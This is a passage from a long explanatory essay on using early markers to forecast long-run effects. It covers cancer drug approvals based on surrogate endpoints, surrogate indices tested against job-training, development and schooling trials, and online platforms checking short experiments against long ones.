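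Chen and colleagues then estimated that if every drug had needed survival results, 38% of the trials would have taken 19 months longer, 34% would have taken 11 months longer, and 28% would have taken the same time. The average delay would have been about 11 months (0.38 × 19 + 0.34 × 11), which would add 12% to the roughly 7.3 years it takes to develop a cancer drug.

That average is probably too low for slow cancers. Companies choose survival as the endpoint mostly where they expect results soon, so the survival trials in the study may be a poor guide to how long survival results would take for other drugs. For ribociclib, they came more than five years after the progression results. Merck's estimate that pembrolizumab reached patients three years sooner is also above the average, but it covers accelerated approval as a whole. The approval came before Merck had done its larger trials, so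 the change of endpoint accounts for only part of the gain.

Companies may also use a marker to reach more patients rather than to finish sooner. Kemp and Prasad compare two drugs for the same type of breast cancer. The makers of T-DM1 tested it in patients whose earlier treatment had failed, and showed longer survival. The makers of pertuzumab tested it in newly treated patients, who are a larger market, and used progression-free survival as the marker. Both trials took about three and a half years. Two drugs can't establish a general pattern, but they show that a trial using a marker can take as long as one that measures survival.

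### Weighing time against error

A regulator can compare the benefit of speed with the cost of mistakes. Let p be the share of drugs approved on a marker that really work, b the benefit to each patient and T the number of years by which the marker speeds up access. Let h be the harm to each patient from a drug that doesn't work, and D the number of years before the regulator removes it. If each drug has the same number of new patients a year, early approval does more good than harm when

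p × b × T > (1 − p) × h × D.

Suppose the FDA approves ten drugs early, each with 1,000 new patients a year. Four of them lengthen life by six months, and patients get them a year sooner, which gains 4 × 1,000 × 6 months, or 2,000 years of life. The other six stay on the market for four years and reach 24,000 patients. If each of those patients loses the equivalent of one month of life to side effects or to missing a better treatment, the loss is also 2,000 years, and early approval produces no net gain.

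If the regulator removed the useless drugs after two years, early approval would break even at two months of harm per patient. If using the marker saved three years and removal still took four, it would break even at three months. The harm also depends on what patients would otherwise have taken, and is smallest when they have no good alternative, which is why regulators limit accelerated approval to serious conditions with few treatments.

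*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated that 178,708 people in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, received cancer drugs under accelerated approval for 90 uses between 2012 and 2020. Of these, 17% took a drug for a use that the FDA or the company later withdrew, and 45% took one with a proven survival benefit. Early access gained about 76,000 years of life, or five months per person on average.

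Three approvals accounted for 68% of the gain: nivolumab for melanoma, and pembrolizumab and pemetrexed for lung cancer. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. The cost per year gained was about $26,000 for melanoma drugs and $4.5 million for breast cancer drugs. These are model estimates. Naci and colleagues inferred from one insurer's claims what each patient was taking a drug to treat, and they projected survival from the medians in trials.

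The result supports both sides, because early access gained years of life overall but most patients took drugs with no proven effect on survival. Most of the years gained came from three drugs, and a rule that delayed all 90 approvals would have lost them. A regulator who could pick out the best drugs in advance would keep nearly all the benefit. The people Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed thought a large effect on the marker was one of the best signs of later success.

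### The dispute over survival

Defenders of markers argue that survival is often the wrong test, partly because of crossover, when patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug after their cancer grows. If a drug adds six months of life no matter when patients start it, and half the comparison group take it later, the average difference in survival between the groups shrinks from six months to three, even though the drug is just as effective.

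Effective treatment after progression makes a survival gain harder to detect, even without crossover. If a drug extends typical survival from 12 months to 16, the hazard ratio is about 0.75, and a trial needs about 380 deaths to detect it. If typical survival is already 48 months because of later treatments, the same four-month gain gives a ratio of about 0.92, and the trial needs about 4,900 deaths. Few trials are that large, so in slow cancers the lack of a significant survival gain is weak evidence that a drug has failed.

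The best example for defenders of marker-based approval is imatinib, a leukaemia drug. It is one of the most effective cancer drugs, but so many patients in the comparison group of its main trial switched to it that a regulator who insisted on a clear survival difference might never have approved it. Survival differences are also hard to show in rare diseases. Kaltenboeck and colleagues mention Barth syndrome, a genetic disorder that weakens the heart. Fewer than 150 people in the United States have it, too few for a large survival trial.

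Critics reply that these arguments could be used to defend too many drugs. Imatinib removed nearly all detectable abnormal cells in most patients, while many drugs are approved based on small effects on weaker markers. Crossover can hide a real benefit by making the groups survive equally long, but they would also survive equally long if the drug were useless, and nobody can tell from the result alone which happened.

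The effect on tumour growth may not be real either. In a breast cancer trial, the drug everolimus delayed progression by 6.5 months but did not lengthen life. Trials often stop counting progression in patients who quit a drug because of side effects. If those patients are also the sickest, the drug looks better than it is. Prasad and a colleague found that the delay could disappear under different assumptions about the patients who left, but this doesn't show that those assumptions were correct.

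Defenders also say that slower tumour growth is valuable in itself, since it can postpone symptoms and harsher treatment. Kemp and Prasad looked for evidence of this among 18 drugs that were approved on a marker but later failed to lengthen life. One improved quality of life, two worsened it, six made no difference, four had mixed results, and five had no data. The more recent record is better but incomplete. Only 35 of the 102 confirmatory trials in Tibau's study had quality-of-life results, and 14 of those showed an improvement.

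Prasad is an author of four of the studies of cancer markers described here, including the estimate of time saved, so the critics' evidence is less independent than the number of papers suggests. But Liu, Tibau and Naci reached similar conclusions with other colleagues, and the basic counts agree.

Critics and defenders of approval on markers disagree less in practice than their rhetoric suggests. Kemp and Prasad accept unvalidated markers for rare, deadly conditions with few treatments, if a trial of survival or quality of life has finished enrolling patients. Most defenders accept that a confirmatory trial has to follow. The two sides still dispute whether slower tumour growth should be enough for regular approval in common cancers. In cancers that kill within a year or two, the critics have the better case, because survival trials need only a little longer. In slow cancers, a survival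 trial could take many years and still give no clear answer. Even then, a regulator could require trials to record enough deaths to rule out serious harm, because some drugs have slowed tumour growth but shortened patients' lives.

### The 2022 reform and what it changed

In December 2022, after the dispute over aducanumab, Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval and gave the agency a faster way to withdraw drugs. Companies must now report on their trials every 180 days instead of once a year. In guidance issued since then, the FDA says it prefers randomised trials for cancer drugs and explains how a single trial can support both accelerated approval and later confirmation. An early analysis of tumour response or progression supports the accelerated approval, and later results from the same patients can provide the confirmation. This avoids the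 problem of recruiting for a second trial once the drug is on sale.

Withdrawals have become much more common. The FDA withdrew six accelerated approvals for cancer between 1999 and 2021, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, and 25 since. The new law doesn't fully explain the increase, because the agency had begun reviewing old approvals before Congress acted, and most companies withdrew their drugs voluntarily when asked. Cases in which companies resisted are a better test of the law. Withdrawal took 11 months for bevacizumab in breast cancer and 30 months for Makena under the old procedure, but seven months for the myeloma drug Pepaxto under the new one.

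Confirmation also seems to have become faster. The average time from accelerated to regular approval for cancer drugs fell from 4.3 years for the period up to 2013 to 2.3 years for 2014 to 2024. If the periods refer to when the drugs were first approved, part of that fall is due to the later average leaving out drugs that have not yet converted to regular approval. A drug first approved in 2022, for example, is counted only if it converted within two years.

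The reform does not require confirmation on survival or quality of life, so a company can still win regular approval with a second marker. It also does not affect drugs that initially receive regular approval on a marker. The FDA can also keep a drug on the market after a failed trial. Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease, missed the main goal of its confirmatory trial, but the agency gave it regular approval for patients who could still walk because some secondary measures had improved.

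### Proposals from April 2026

The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a US organisation that assesses whether drugs are worth their price, published further proposals in the paper by Kaltenboeck and colleagues. The proposals drew on 15 interviews and a meeting with drug companies, insurers and patient advocates, so the paper is a good guide to what these groups might accept. It does not test whether the proposals would work.

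The proposal most relevant to markers would have the FDA publish a forecast before the confirmatory trial. The forecast would state how large an effect on the marker the agency considers promising, what benefit to patients it expects as a result, and when that benefit should appear. If the trial failed, the agency would publish an "after action" report explaining why. The FDA currently has no process for reconsidering a marker when a drug fails, so the next company may rely on the same marker.

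A published forecast would also make it harder to lower the standard afterwards. When the FDA considered eteplirsen, a drug for the same muscle disease as Elevidys, key staff thought patients would need at least 10% of the normal level of a missing muscle protein. The agency approved the drug in 2016 on levels below 1%. Its officials may have had good reasons, but they would have had to explain them if the threshold had been public.

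Other proposals aim to limit the damage when a marker is wrong:

- The FDA would rate the uncertainty of each accelerated approval, and doctors would obtain patients' consent after explaining it.
- Insurers would pay no more than the expected benefit is worth, and for the most uncertain drugs the payment would depend on results.
- The FDA would start withdrawal if a company missed its deadline without an acceptable reason.
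- Accelerated approval would cover only conditions that shorten life by more than a set amount.

In the earlier inequality, faster withdrawal reduces D, the time that useless drugs stay on the market. Limiting the route to the most serious conditions should reduce h, the harm from each mistake, because those patients have less to lose. Only the forecasts and the reports on failed trials might make the marker a better predictor over time.

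Each proposal has a drawback. Insurers might use the uncertainty ratings as a reason to refuse payment, and small companies often need income from early sales to pay for the confirmatory trial. Re-examining old approvals would take staff, and the FDA has lost many to layoffs. The reports on failed trials would probably require a new law, because the agency must keep confidential much of what companies submit during drug development.

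## Social programmes whose long-run effects are already known

Economists can test forecasts based on early markers by taking a finished trial of a programme, hiding its long-run results, predicting them from the early ones, and comparing the prediction with what happened. The approach goes back to Robert LaLonde, who in 1986 checked whether comparisons without randomisation could reproduce the result of a randomised job-training trial.

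### California's job-training trial

Athey and colleagues tested their surrogate index on GAIN (Greater Avenues for Independence), a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside County, staff urged people to take any job they could get, while other counties put more emphasis on training. Random assignment gave 4,405 people access to the Riverside programme and denied it to 1,040. State records cover their employment and earnings for the next nine years (36 quarters). Over that period, the programme raised the average share of people in work by 6.4 percentage points and average earnings by $249 a quarter.

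The researchers set aside Riverside's late results to imitate someone who couldn't wait nine years. They used data on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments related to employment over the full nine years, ignoring who had been in the programme there. They then used that relationship to predict Riverside's results. The table compares this surrogate index with simple extrapolation, which assumes that the average effect so far will last.

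| Quarters of data used | Simple extrapolation (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |
| True effect over 36 quarters | 6.4 | 6.4 |

Simple extrapolation from the first six quarters gives nearly twice the true effect, because the effect faded. The running averages in the table imply that it fell from 11.7 points in the first year and a half to about 2 points in the last.

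The index allows for fading because it is based on how much people with and without early jobs worked over the full nine years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in the other counties who had a job early on spent 60% of the nine years in work, and those without one spent 10%. The gap is 50 percentage points rather than 100 because some people lose their early jobs and others find work later. If the programme puts an extra 12 people in every 100 into early jobs, the index predicts a long-run effect of 12 × 0.5 = 6 percentage points.

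With one quarter of data, the index's estimate was far too low because the programme had barely begun to work. The programme's effect rose from 4.9 points in the first quarter to about 12.5 in the second. Athey and colleagues could check surrogacy directly because they had the long-run outcomes withheld from the index. Among people with the same first-quarter results, employment over the nine years was still 5.2 points higher for those in the programme, almost exactly the amount by which the index's estimate fell short. With six quarters of data, the remaining difference was only 0.4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

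Part of the match at six quarters is built in, because the nine-year average includes the six quarters the researchers had already seen. Those quarters account for about 30% of the total effect. The index still did well on the remaining 30 quarters, where it implies an average effect of 5.0 points and the true figure was 5.3. For earnings, the index predicted $239 a quarter and simple extrapolation predicted $327, while the true figure was $249.

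Small differences between these figures mean little. With all 36 quarters of data, the index should match the true effect exactly, but its published estimate is 5.8 points. Two other ways of combining the same data gave 6.3 and 6.5 points at six quarters, and 7.3 and 7.5 at eighteen. The true effect is also an estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.0 to 8.8 points.

### A good forecast from a failed assumption

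The Riverside forecast was accurate even though its comparability assumption failed. Among people with the same background and the same results over the first six quarters, later employment was about 1.1 percentage points lower in Riverside than elsewhere, a gap three times its standard error.

If the index overstates employment by 1.1 points both for people in the programme and for those outside it, the difference between the two groups is still correct. The forecast goes wrong only if this gap varies with the markers, for example because early jobs did not last as long in Riverside as in Los Angeles. The test measured only the average gap, so it could not detect such variation. Riverside passed the same test with one quarter of data, even though the forecast was least accurate at that point.

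A researcher with only six quarters of data could not have known that the forecast would be good. Without surrogacy, the effect could have been anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 points. If surrogacy holds but comparability may not, the range is −7.6 to +19.4. In both cases, the programme could have reduced employment.

In the World Bank's *Using a Surrogate Index to estimate long-term treatment impacts*, the economist David McKenzie describes how a surrogate index could fail, using an example from his work on wage subsidies for young women in Jordan. Suppose 40 women in every 100 always work, 40 never do, and 20 work only while they have a subsidy. The subsidy raises employment at age 23 from 40% to 60%. In older records, the women who worked at 23 still work at 30 and the others don't, so the index predicts a 20-point gain at 30. The true gain is zero, because the 20 women stop working when the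 subsidy ends.

McKenzie would trust an index more if it included results from after the subsidy ended, along with wages, hours and attitudes to work. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a statistical correction for hidden differences between people, such as how attached they are to work. But the correction needs a measurement related to the hidden difference, which a short follow-up may not have collected.

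### Nine trials in poorer countries

A good result in one county could be luck. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) repeats this kind of test on nine randomised trials in Latin America, South Asia and East Africa. The programmes included cash grants to tiny businesses in Sri Lanka, psychotherapy for depressed mothers in Pakistan and deworming pills for schoolchildren in Kenya. Outcomes were measured 5 to 20 years after treatment.

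In their main test, they learned the prediction from each trial's own control group. Both sets of data therefore came from the same place and time, which removes most worries about comparability. They tried five prediction methods, from a regression on a single marker to machine learning, and compared the forecasts with the actual results for 743 combinations of treatment, outcome and markers.

On average, all five methods underestimated the true effect by about 0.05 standard deviations. The average true effect was 0.105 standard deviations, so the typical estimate was only about half the true size. If incomes in a village had a standard deviation of $1,000, a programme that raised them by $105 would appear to raise them by about $55.

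The size of the error also varied a lot. For the method that Bernard and colleagues studied most closely, the typical error, counting both the average shortfall and the variation around it, was 0.102 standard deviations, about as large as the average effect. If the errors follow a bell curve, nearly three in ten forecasts were too high. The index is therefore not a reliable lower bound on any single programme's benefit, although Bernard and colleagues suggest treating it as a reasonable one.

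The index does give more precise estimates. Its standard errors were on average 52% as large as those from the real long-run results, because it leaves out changes in people's lives unrelated to the markers. Bernard and colleagues point out that a researcher might therefore prefer the index even when the long-run results are available.

Whether that is a good trade depends on the trial's size. If the index were always too low by exactly 0.05, its typical error would be smaller than that of the real results whenever the trial's standard error was above about 0.06. But the bias varies from case to case, and accounting for that variation raises the threshold to about 0.12. It would be hard to detect the average effect in these studies with a trial that imprecise, so the real results are worth having for most decisions.

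### Why the estimates were too low

Bernard and colleagues think the estimates were low mainly because some of the programmes' effects did not pass through the measured markers. Deworming, for example, might raise adult income partly by improving children's social skills, which a trial may not have measured. Missing such an effect makes the estimate too low when it works in the same direction as the measured effects, which is likely for a programme that helps people in several ways.

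They also attribute the shortfall to the prediction itself. People with very high or low outcomes had predictions much closer to the average, and predicted outcomes rose by only about 0.12 for each unit of the real outcome. This explanation is less convincing, because even a well-calibrated prediction from incomplete information varies less than the outcome does. If the treatment affected the outcome only through the markers, the unpredictable part would average out within each group, and the estimated effect would still be correct. The shortfall also appeared with ordinary linear regression, so the choice of algorithm is probably not the cause.

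They could not establish when the index works best:

- **Time:** The typical error grew by about 0.009 standard deviations for each extra year between the markers and the outcome, but this could be chance.
- **Complexity:** The average error, ignoring its direction, was 0.059 for simple programmes such as cash transfers and 0.107 for complex ones such as psychotherapy. With only 16 treatments, this could be chance too, and the difference disappeared in comparisons within the same trial.
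- **Accuracy of the prediction:** The correlation between predicted and real outcomes ranged from 0.016 to 0.92, but a high correlation did not go with a smaller error in the estimated effect. This is awkward for anyone choosing markers, because accuracy is the easiest thing to check in old records.

Adding information about people's backgrounds made the estimates slightly worse. Children from richer families are more likely to attend both high school and university, so an index that ignores wealth exaggerates how much high school matters. In these trials, this exaggeration happened to offset part of the shortfall. Bernard and colleagues advise against relying on the two errors to cancel out.

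The nine trials may also make the method look more accurate than it is. Researchers usually do long-term follow-ups of programmes whose early effects were large and seemed likely to last, and the long-run effects of such programmes are easier to forecast. On the other hand, the original researchers did not collect their data to build an index, and the method might forecast better in a trial designed to measure more of the ways a programme affects the outcome.

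The effects of these programmes changed over time in very different ways. In Uganda, cash grants to groups of young people raised incomes after two and four years, but most of the effects had disappeared by the ninth year because the control group had caught up. In India, the benefits of giving very poor households assets and training grew for seven years and were still there after ten. In Pakistan, therapy cut the rate of depression among mothers by 39 percentage points after one year but only five after seven, though the mothers still had more control over money and invested more in their children.

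### School gains that fade while adult gains appear

Childhood programmes provide the best-known cases in which a marker fades but the benefit lasts. In the 1960s, researchers in Ypsilanti, Michigan, gave 58 poor Black children a place at the Perry preschool and compared them with 65 similar children who did not attend. The preschool group's IQ gains disappeared within a few years. At age 40, however, 60% of them earned more than $20,000 a year, compared with 40% of the others, and fewer had been arrested many times. Judging the programme by IQ scores at age ten would have missed these benefits.

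Perry was tiny, but Project STAR, a much larger experiment, had a similar pattern. It began in Tennessee in 1985 and randomly assigned about 11,600 children to small or regular classes for up to four years, from kindergarten to third grade. Pupils in small classes scored about five percentile points higher while they were in them, but by eighth grade the gain had shrunk to one or two points. Raj Chetty, John Friedman and colleagues linked the children to tax records in 2011 and found that those from small classes were 1.8 percentage points more likely to be in college at age 20. They found no clear effect on earnings at age 27, though the estimate was imprecise.

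They also compared pupils randomly assigned to better or worse kindergarten classes, measuring class quality by the end-of-year test scores of each pupil's classmates. Better classes raised test scores at first, and that gain faded too, but the pupils went on to earn more as adults. Their effort and behaviour in school had stayed better, which may explain the lasting benefit.

These results show that a later marker is not always a better one. In GAIN, waiting for more data improved the forecast because the programme's effect really did fade. In STAR, a forecast based on early-grade scores would have shown a lasting benefit, but one based on eighth-grade scores would have missed most of it. Susan Dynarski and colleagues found that STAR's effects on test scores during the experiment were an excellent predictor of its effects on college. Combining scores from every grade into an index would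 not necessarily solve the problem. In ordinary school records, recent scores usually predict adult outcomes better than old ones, so the index would give most weight to the later scores, where STAR's effect had faded.

A programme can have lasting benefits that don't show up in test scores at any age. Boston used lotteries to fill places in its public preschools around 2000. Researchers who followed more than 4,000 of the applicants found that preschool had no detectable effect on state test scores, but it raised the share who started college on time by about 8 percentage points and reduced suspensions and juvenile detention. An index that included discipline records might have captured some of the benefit.

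Early gains can also turn into losses. Children who won places by lottery in Tennessee's state preschool programme did better at the end of the preschool year than those who lost the lottery, but by sixth grade they had lower test scores and more disciplinary problems. Nobody yet knows how they will do as adults. Officials therefore can't assume that a programme whose test-score gains have faded will still benefit participants in the long run. Researchers have followed participants into adulthood for only a few childhood programmes, and the famous successes are probably overrepresented among them.

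### When ordinary records point the wrong way

Older records can mislead even about the early effect of a programme. *Combining Experimental and Observational Data to Estimate Treatment Effects* (Athey, Chetty and Imbens, 2020) compared STAR with New York school records. In STAR, small classes raised third-grade scores by 0.181. In New York, pupils in small classes scored 0.087 lower in third grade and 0.183 lower in eighth. The most likely reason is that New York put more struggling pupils in small classes, though the effect of class size may also differ between the two places.

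They use the experiment to estimate the distortion and then remove it from the later results. If small classes also raise third-grade scores by 0.181 in New York, the third-grade comparison there is too low by 0.268. The correction assumes that the same hidden differences distort both third-grade and eighth-grade scores, an assumption called latent unconfoundedness. Suppose each point of hidden disadvantage in third grade leads to 0.8 points in eighth. The eighth-grade distortion is then 0.8 × 0.268 = 0.214, and the corrected effect is −0.183 + 0.214, or about +0.03.

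The 0.8 is invented, but the real analysis also changed the estimate from negative to positive. A later version, *The Experimental Selection Correction Estimator* (Athey, Chetty and Imbens, 2025), reports that the corrected estimates reproduce STAR's effects on test scores and imply that cutting class sizes by 25% raises high-school graduation rates by 0.7 percentage points. The usual remedy, adjusting for pupils' recorded characteristics, had made no difference.

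An alternative assumption is that the distortion stays the same size over time. In the example, the corrected eighth-grade effect would then be −0.183 + 0.268, or about +0.09. Park and Sasaki (2024), in *A Bracketing Relationship for Long-Term Policy Evaluation*, show that under certain conditions the two assumptions give a lower and an upper bound, and that the true effect lies between them if either holds. When they hid the late results of an education experiment and tried to recover them, the lower bound came close to the real effect.

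Unlike a surrogate index, these corrections need long-run records of people who received the treatment. Researchers can use the corrections for class size because schools have always had some small classes, but not for a kind of programme nobody has tried before. The corrections also need the experiment's results to apply in the new place. *Heterogeneity and Endogenous Compliance*, a reanalysis of STAR, found that the effect of class size on test scores differed greatly between schools and was clear in only a few of them.

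### When early success attracts more help

An index can also exaggerate a programme's effect if people who did well early received extra help later. Battocchi, Dillon and colleagues studied this problem at Microsoft Research in *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021), using the example of a company that invests in customers to increase their purchases. Companies often invest more in customers whose purchases are already growing, just as a college might give scholarships to students with good first-year grades.

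Suppose a new offer raises a customer's purchases by $100 this month, and half of the increase carries over to next month. Its true effect over two months is $150. In the past, the company responded to every extra $100 of purchases with more support, which raised the next month's purchases by another $40, so in the old records an extra $100 in one month goes with an extra $190 over two months. An index learned from those records would estimate the new offer's effect at $190, which is $40 too high because it includes the effect of the later support.

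An index learned from old records can also err the other way and undervalue early success. Schools often give extra tutoring to pupils who fall behind, which narrows the later gap between high and low scorers. In the company example, if support went to customers with low purchases and had the same effect, the old records would show a gain of only $110 for every extra $100 this month.

Battocchi and colleagues correct the records before building the index:

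1. They estimate how much each later round of support raised purchases.
2. They subtract those gains from the long-run outcome.
3. They train the index to predict what remains.

In the example, this removes the $40 and leaves the true effect of $150. The method works only if the company recorded its reasons for giving later support. Otherwise, the estimated effect of that support may include results that promising customers would have produced without it. The method also requires some customers with similar early results who received no further support, for comparison. Battocchi and colleagues tested the method on partly simulated data modelled on three years of a large company's customer records, which is a weaker test than hiding the results of a real trial.

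The corrected index predicts what would happen without further support, so it is the right figure for judging the offer on its own. If the company will keep supporting successful customers, $190 is the better sales forecast, but the company also has to count the cost of the extra support.

### A public library of indices

Athey and colleagues propose a public library of surrogate indices, with GAIN as the first entry. The research group Opportunity Insights has invited other researchers to contribute indices that reproduced an experiment's known long-run effect. An agency starting a job-training programme could use the library to look up which early results to collect and how long to wait before making a forecast.

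Some evidence suggests that surrogates identified in one trial could be useful beyond it. In an earlier version of the GAIN analysis, described by McKenzie, researchers built the surrogate index from data on Riverside's participants and used it to predict results in the other three places. The predictions were good even though those places put more emphasis on training. In the development trials, Bernard and colleagues found that largely the same markers were useful for different treatments within a trial. The best marker was often an earlier value of the outcome itself, such as income after four years for predicting income after nine.

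Filling the library would be slow. In *Using RCTs to Estimate Long-Run Impacts in Development Economics*, Bouguen, Huang and colleagues found that researchers had followed relatively few development trials over the long run but could realistically follow many more. A handful of finished trials is enough to test an existing index, but according to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), learning one from experiments alone takes at least as many long-run experiments as the index has markers. The six-quarter GAIN index has 18 markers, three for each quarter, so Athey and colleagues instead learned its weights from ordinary differences between people.

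If researchers try dozens of sets of markers on one trial to find the smallest set worth recording, some will match the known result by luck. They could reduce this risk by choosing the markers with some trials and testing them on others. Luck is an unlikely explanation for the GAIN match, because the index stayed between 5.8 and 6.5 points however many quarters beyond the sixth the researchers used. But the true GAIN effect could be anywhere from 4.0 to 8.8 points, so even a perfect match can't establish that the index is accurate to within a point or two.

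Predicting slow outcomes also requires old records. To predict earnings at 30 from test scores at five, researchers need data on people who took the tests at least 25 years ago. If employers now value different skills, the index will be out of date before anyone can use it. GAIN's nine-year delay is short by comparison, and its markers are close to the outcome because both measure employment.

The hardest cases for the library are programmes that work in a new way. Suppose a city pays people a bonus for staying in work for six quarters. Employment and earnings would rise in every quarter that the GAIN index uses, so the index would predict a large long-run effect. But if people left their jobs once the bonus ended, most of that effect would not occur. The index's success with job-search programmes doesn't show how long people stay in jobs they were paid a bonus to keep.

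The library would also contain few programmes whose benefits appear late, because researchers and funders have little reason to follow people for decades after a programme with no early effect. Drug companies likewise abandon drugs that leave the marker unchanged. Someone has to follow at least some programmes whatever their early results to find late benefits. *Evaluating for the long term* reports that online companies, which face the same choice over much shorter periods, agreed that it is often worth running some long experiments to check an index.

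## Online platforms that check short experiments against long ones

Online companies run far more randomised experiments than anyone who studies social programmes, and they can keep a few going for months or years. To test a change, a company shows it to a random group of users and compares them with users who don't see it. According to *Evaluating for the long term*, platforms with more than ten million monthly users run between 10,000 and 100,000 such tests a year, and some run more. Most tests last two weeks or less, but at least seven platforms have tested a single change for three months or longer.

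The paper, published in August 2026, came out of a day-long workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities tried to agree on what the industry had learned. Their standard example is a company that changes how it ranks posts. The company wants to know how many people will use the service daily in six months, but it has only seven days of data on clicks, likes and return visits.

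### How often early and late results agree

Most of the experts thought that effects seldom reverse direction between the short and long run. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they had found no experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. Most tests find no significant effect at either point, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Effects more often change in size. When Pinterest introduced badges, daily active users rose by 7%, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%.

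The best public evidence that short experiments agree with long ones comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reanalysed 200 finished tests of recommendation algorithms, which had compared 1,098 new versions with the existing one. They predicted each version's effect over 63 days from the first 14 days of data, using only early values of the outcome itself, which researchers call autosurrogates. The prediction and the 63-day result led to the same conclusion for about 95% of the versions. Following the predictions would never have meant launching a version that turned out to be significantly harmful.

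Agreement of 95% is less impressive when few changes work. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 versions show a significant gain after 63 days and none does harm. A company that launched none of them would agree with the 63-day results 90% of the time. The Netflix index found 65% of the versions with a gain, and 79% of the versions it picked had one. At those rates, it would pick 82 versions, 17 of them wrongly, and miss 35 that had a gain. That makes 52 errors in 1,000, or about 95% agreement.

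The published figures are also not quite consistent. Zhang and colleagues report that 79% of the 63-day results and about 86.5% of the predictions were not significant. If both figures describe the same versions, the two methods disagreed on at least 7.5% of them and agreed on at most 92.5%.

Zhang and colleagues still make a reasonable case for short tests. A company that finds only 65% of the good versions needs about 50% more tests to find the same number. Cutting each test from nine weeks to two could allow up to four times as many. This assumes the extra tests cost little and the company has enough good ideas to test.

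The long-run outcome also covered only 63 days, and it was an average that included the 14 days used for the prediction. If a version's effect had been constant for two weeks and then disappeared, the 63-day average would still have been 22% of the early effect. Agreement between the prediction and the outcome is therefore weak evidence about effects after a year.

The workshop experts agreed that a single autosurrogate, such as daily use after one week as a guide to daily use after six months, is often hard to improve on. It is also easy to explain, which matters because managers want to know why a marker moved and tend to distrust a complicated index when they can't see the reason. But the experts mostly judged markers by whether they led to the same decisions as the long-term outcome, which is an easier test than estimating the size of an effect.

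Autosurrogates work less well for rare events and radically new products. A travel company will see few bookings in a week, so it needs earlier signs that people intend to travel. Early revenue can also be a poor guide to later revenue if the company can raise early revenue by annoying its users.

### When the early answer was wrong

Some changes reversed direction. The Facebook filter and YouTube results below come from *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), and the other two come from the 2026 workshop paper.

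| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality filters for a random group of users | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after one month | Activity lower after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the comparison group after three months |
| Facebook sent only the most relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent higher after a year |
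| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | Users put more effort into refining their searches | Users gradually came back less often |

Facebook's filter experiment was a kind of holdout, in which a company withholds a change, or a set of changes, from a randomly chosen group for a long time. The filters that mattered most were those against clickbait and sites that exist mainly to show adverts. If Facebook had judged the filters after one month, it would have concluded that they reduced activity and might have removed them for everyone.

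The evidence for these two reversals is weak in places. The Facebook figures come from leaked internal documents and a journalist's book, and the YouTube figures come from an executive quoted in a business book. Neither set of figures includes the size of the later effect or a confidence interval.

An experiment at Pandora, an American music service, provides much better evidence of an effect that grew slowly. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the 21-month experiment, which began in June 2014 and included almost 35 million listeners. Pandora assigned listeners to three, four or six advertising breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 adverts in each. Some breaks went unsold, so the group assigned the most adverts heard 5.0 an hour and the group assigned the fewest heard 2.7.

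At first, 1% more adverts reduced listening on Pandora by about 0.02%, but by the end the reduction was 0.07%. The effect kept growing for 12 to 15 months. According to the 2026 paper, effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. About 18% of the final drop came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora, and the rest came from people using it on fewer days or not at all.

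In a second Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months, listening also took over a year to settle. Paid subscriptions settled in less than six months, according to *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*. Even within one company, a test long enough for one outcome may be too short for another.

The long-run effect may be three times the short-run effect and still not change the decision. At Pandora, playing 10% more adverts an hour reduces listening by 0.7% in the long run, so the total number of adverts played rises by about 9.2%, compared with 9.8% using the short-run figure. The difference matters only if an hour of listening is worth much more to Pandora than the adverts in it.

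### What the reversals have in common

Most of these cases involve something that users notice only after they have clicked, watched or listened. The economist Tom Cunningham (*Ranking by Engagement*, 2023) compares ranking by clicks to selling apples by their looks, which would leave people with beautiful apples that have little taste. A click records how attractive a headline was, but a disappointed reader can react only later, by coming back less often.

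That later reaction is slow. The workshop experts estimated that a change in social media ranking takes around a month to have half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the remaining effect halves every month, a one-week test shows about 15% of the eventual effect and a two-week test about 28%.

The effect of a change can reverse over time if it brings a quick gain and a slow loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clickbait immediately raises posts viewed per visit by 1% but eventually reduces visits by 2%. After a week, visits have fallen by only 0.3%, so total views are up about 0.7%. After a month, the gain and the loss cancel out, and in the long run total views are down about 1%.

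The same pattern appears in games that push players hard to spend money, which raises revenue until the players leave. The opposite happened after YouTube stopped ranking videos purely by clicks in 2012 and began to count watch time. Clicks fell at first, but more users stayed in the long run.

The results of Airbnb's pricing tests can reverse for a different reason. Guests book some nights months ahead and others at the last minute, and the best price changes as the date approaches. A short test covers only part of the time each night is on sale.

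A company can use these patterns to decide which changes need a longer test, most obviously changes to content quality, advertising, pricing and notifications. But researchers identified the patterns by looking back at known reversals, and nobody has published a systematic count of how often the effects of other kinds of change reverse.

### Learning from experiments instead of correlations

To build a better marker than the autosurrogate, a company has to decide how much weight to give each early measurement. It could learn the weights from ordinary user records, as Athey and colleagues did with job-training data. But on a platform, people with more free time both click more and stay longer, so clicks would look like a cause of loyalty in those records even if getting people to click more did nothing to keep them.

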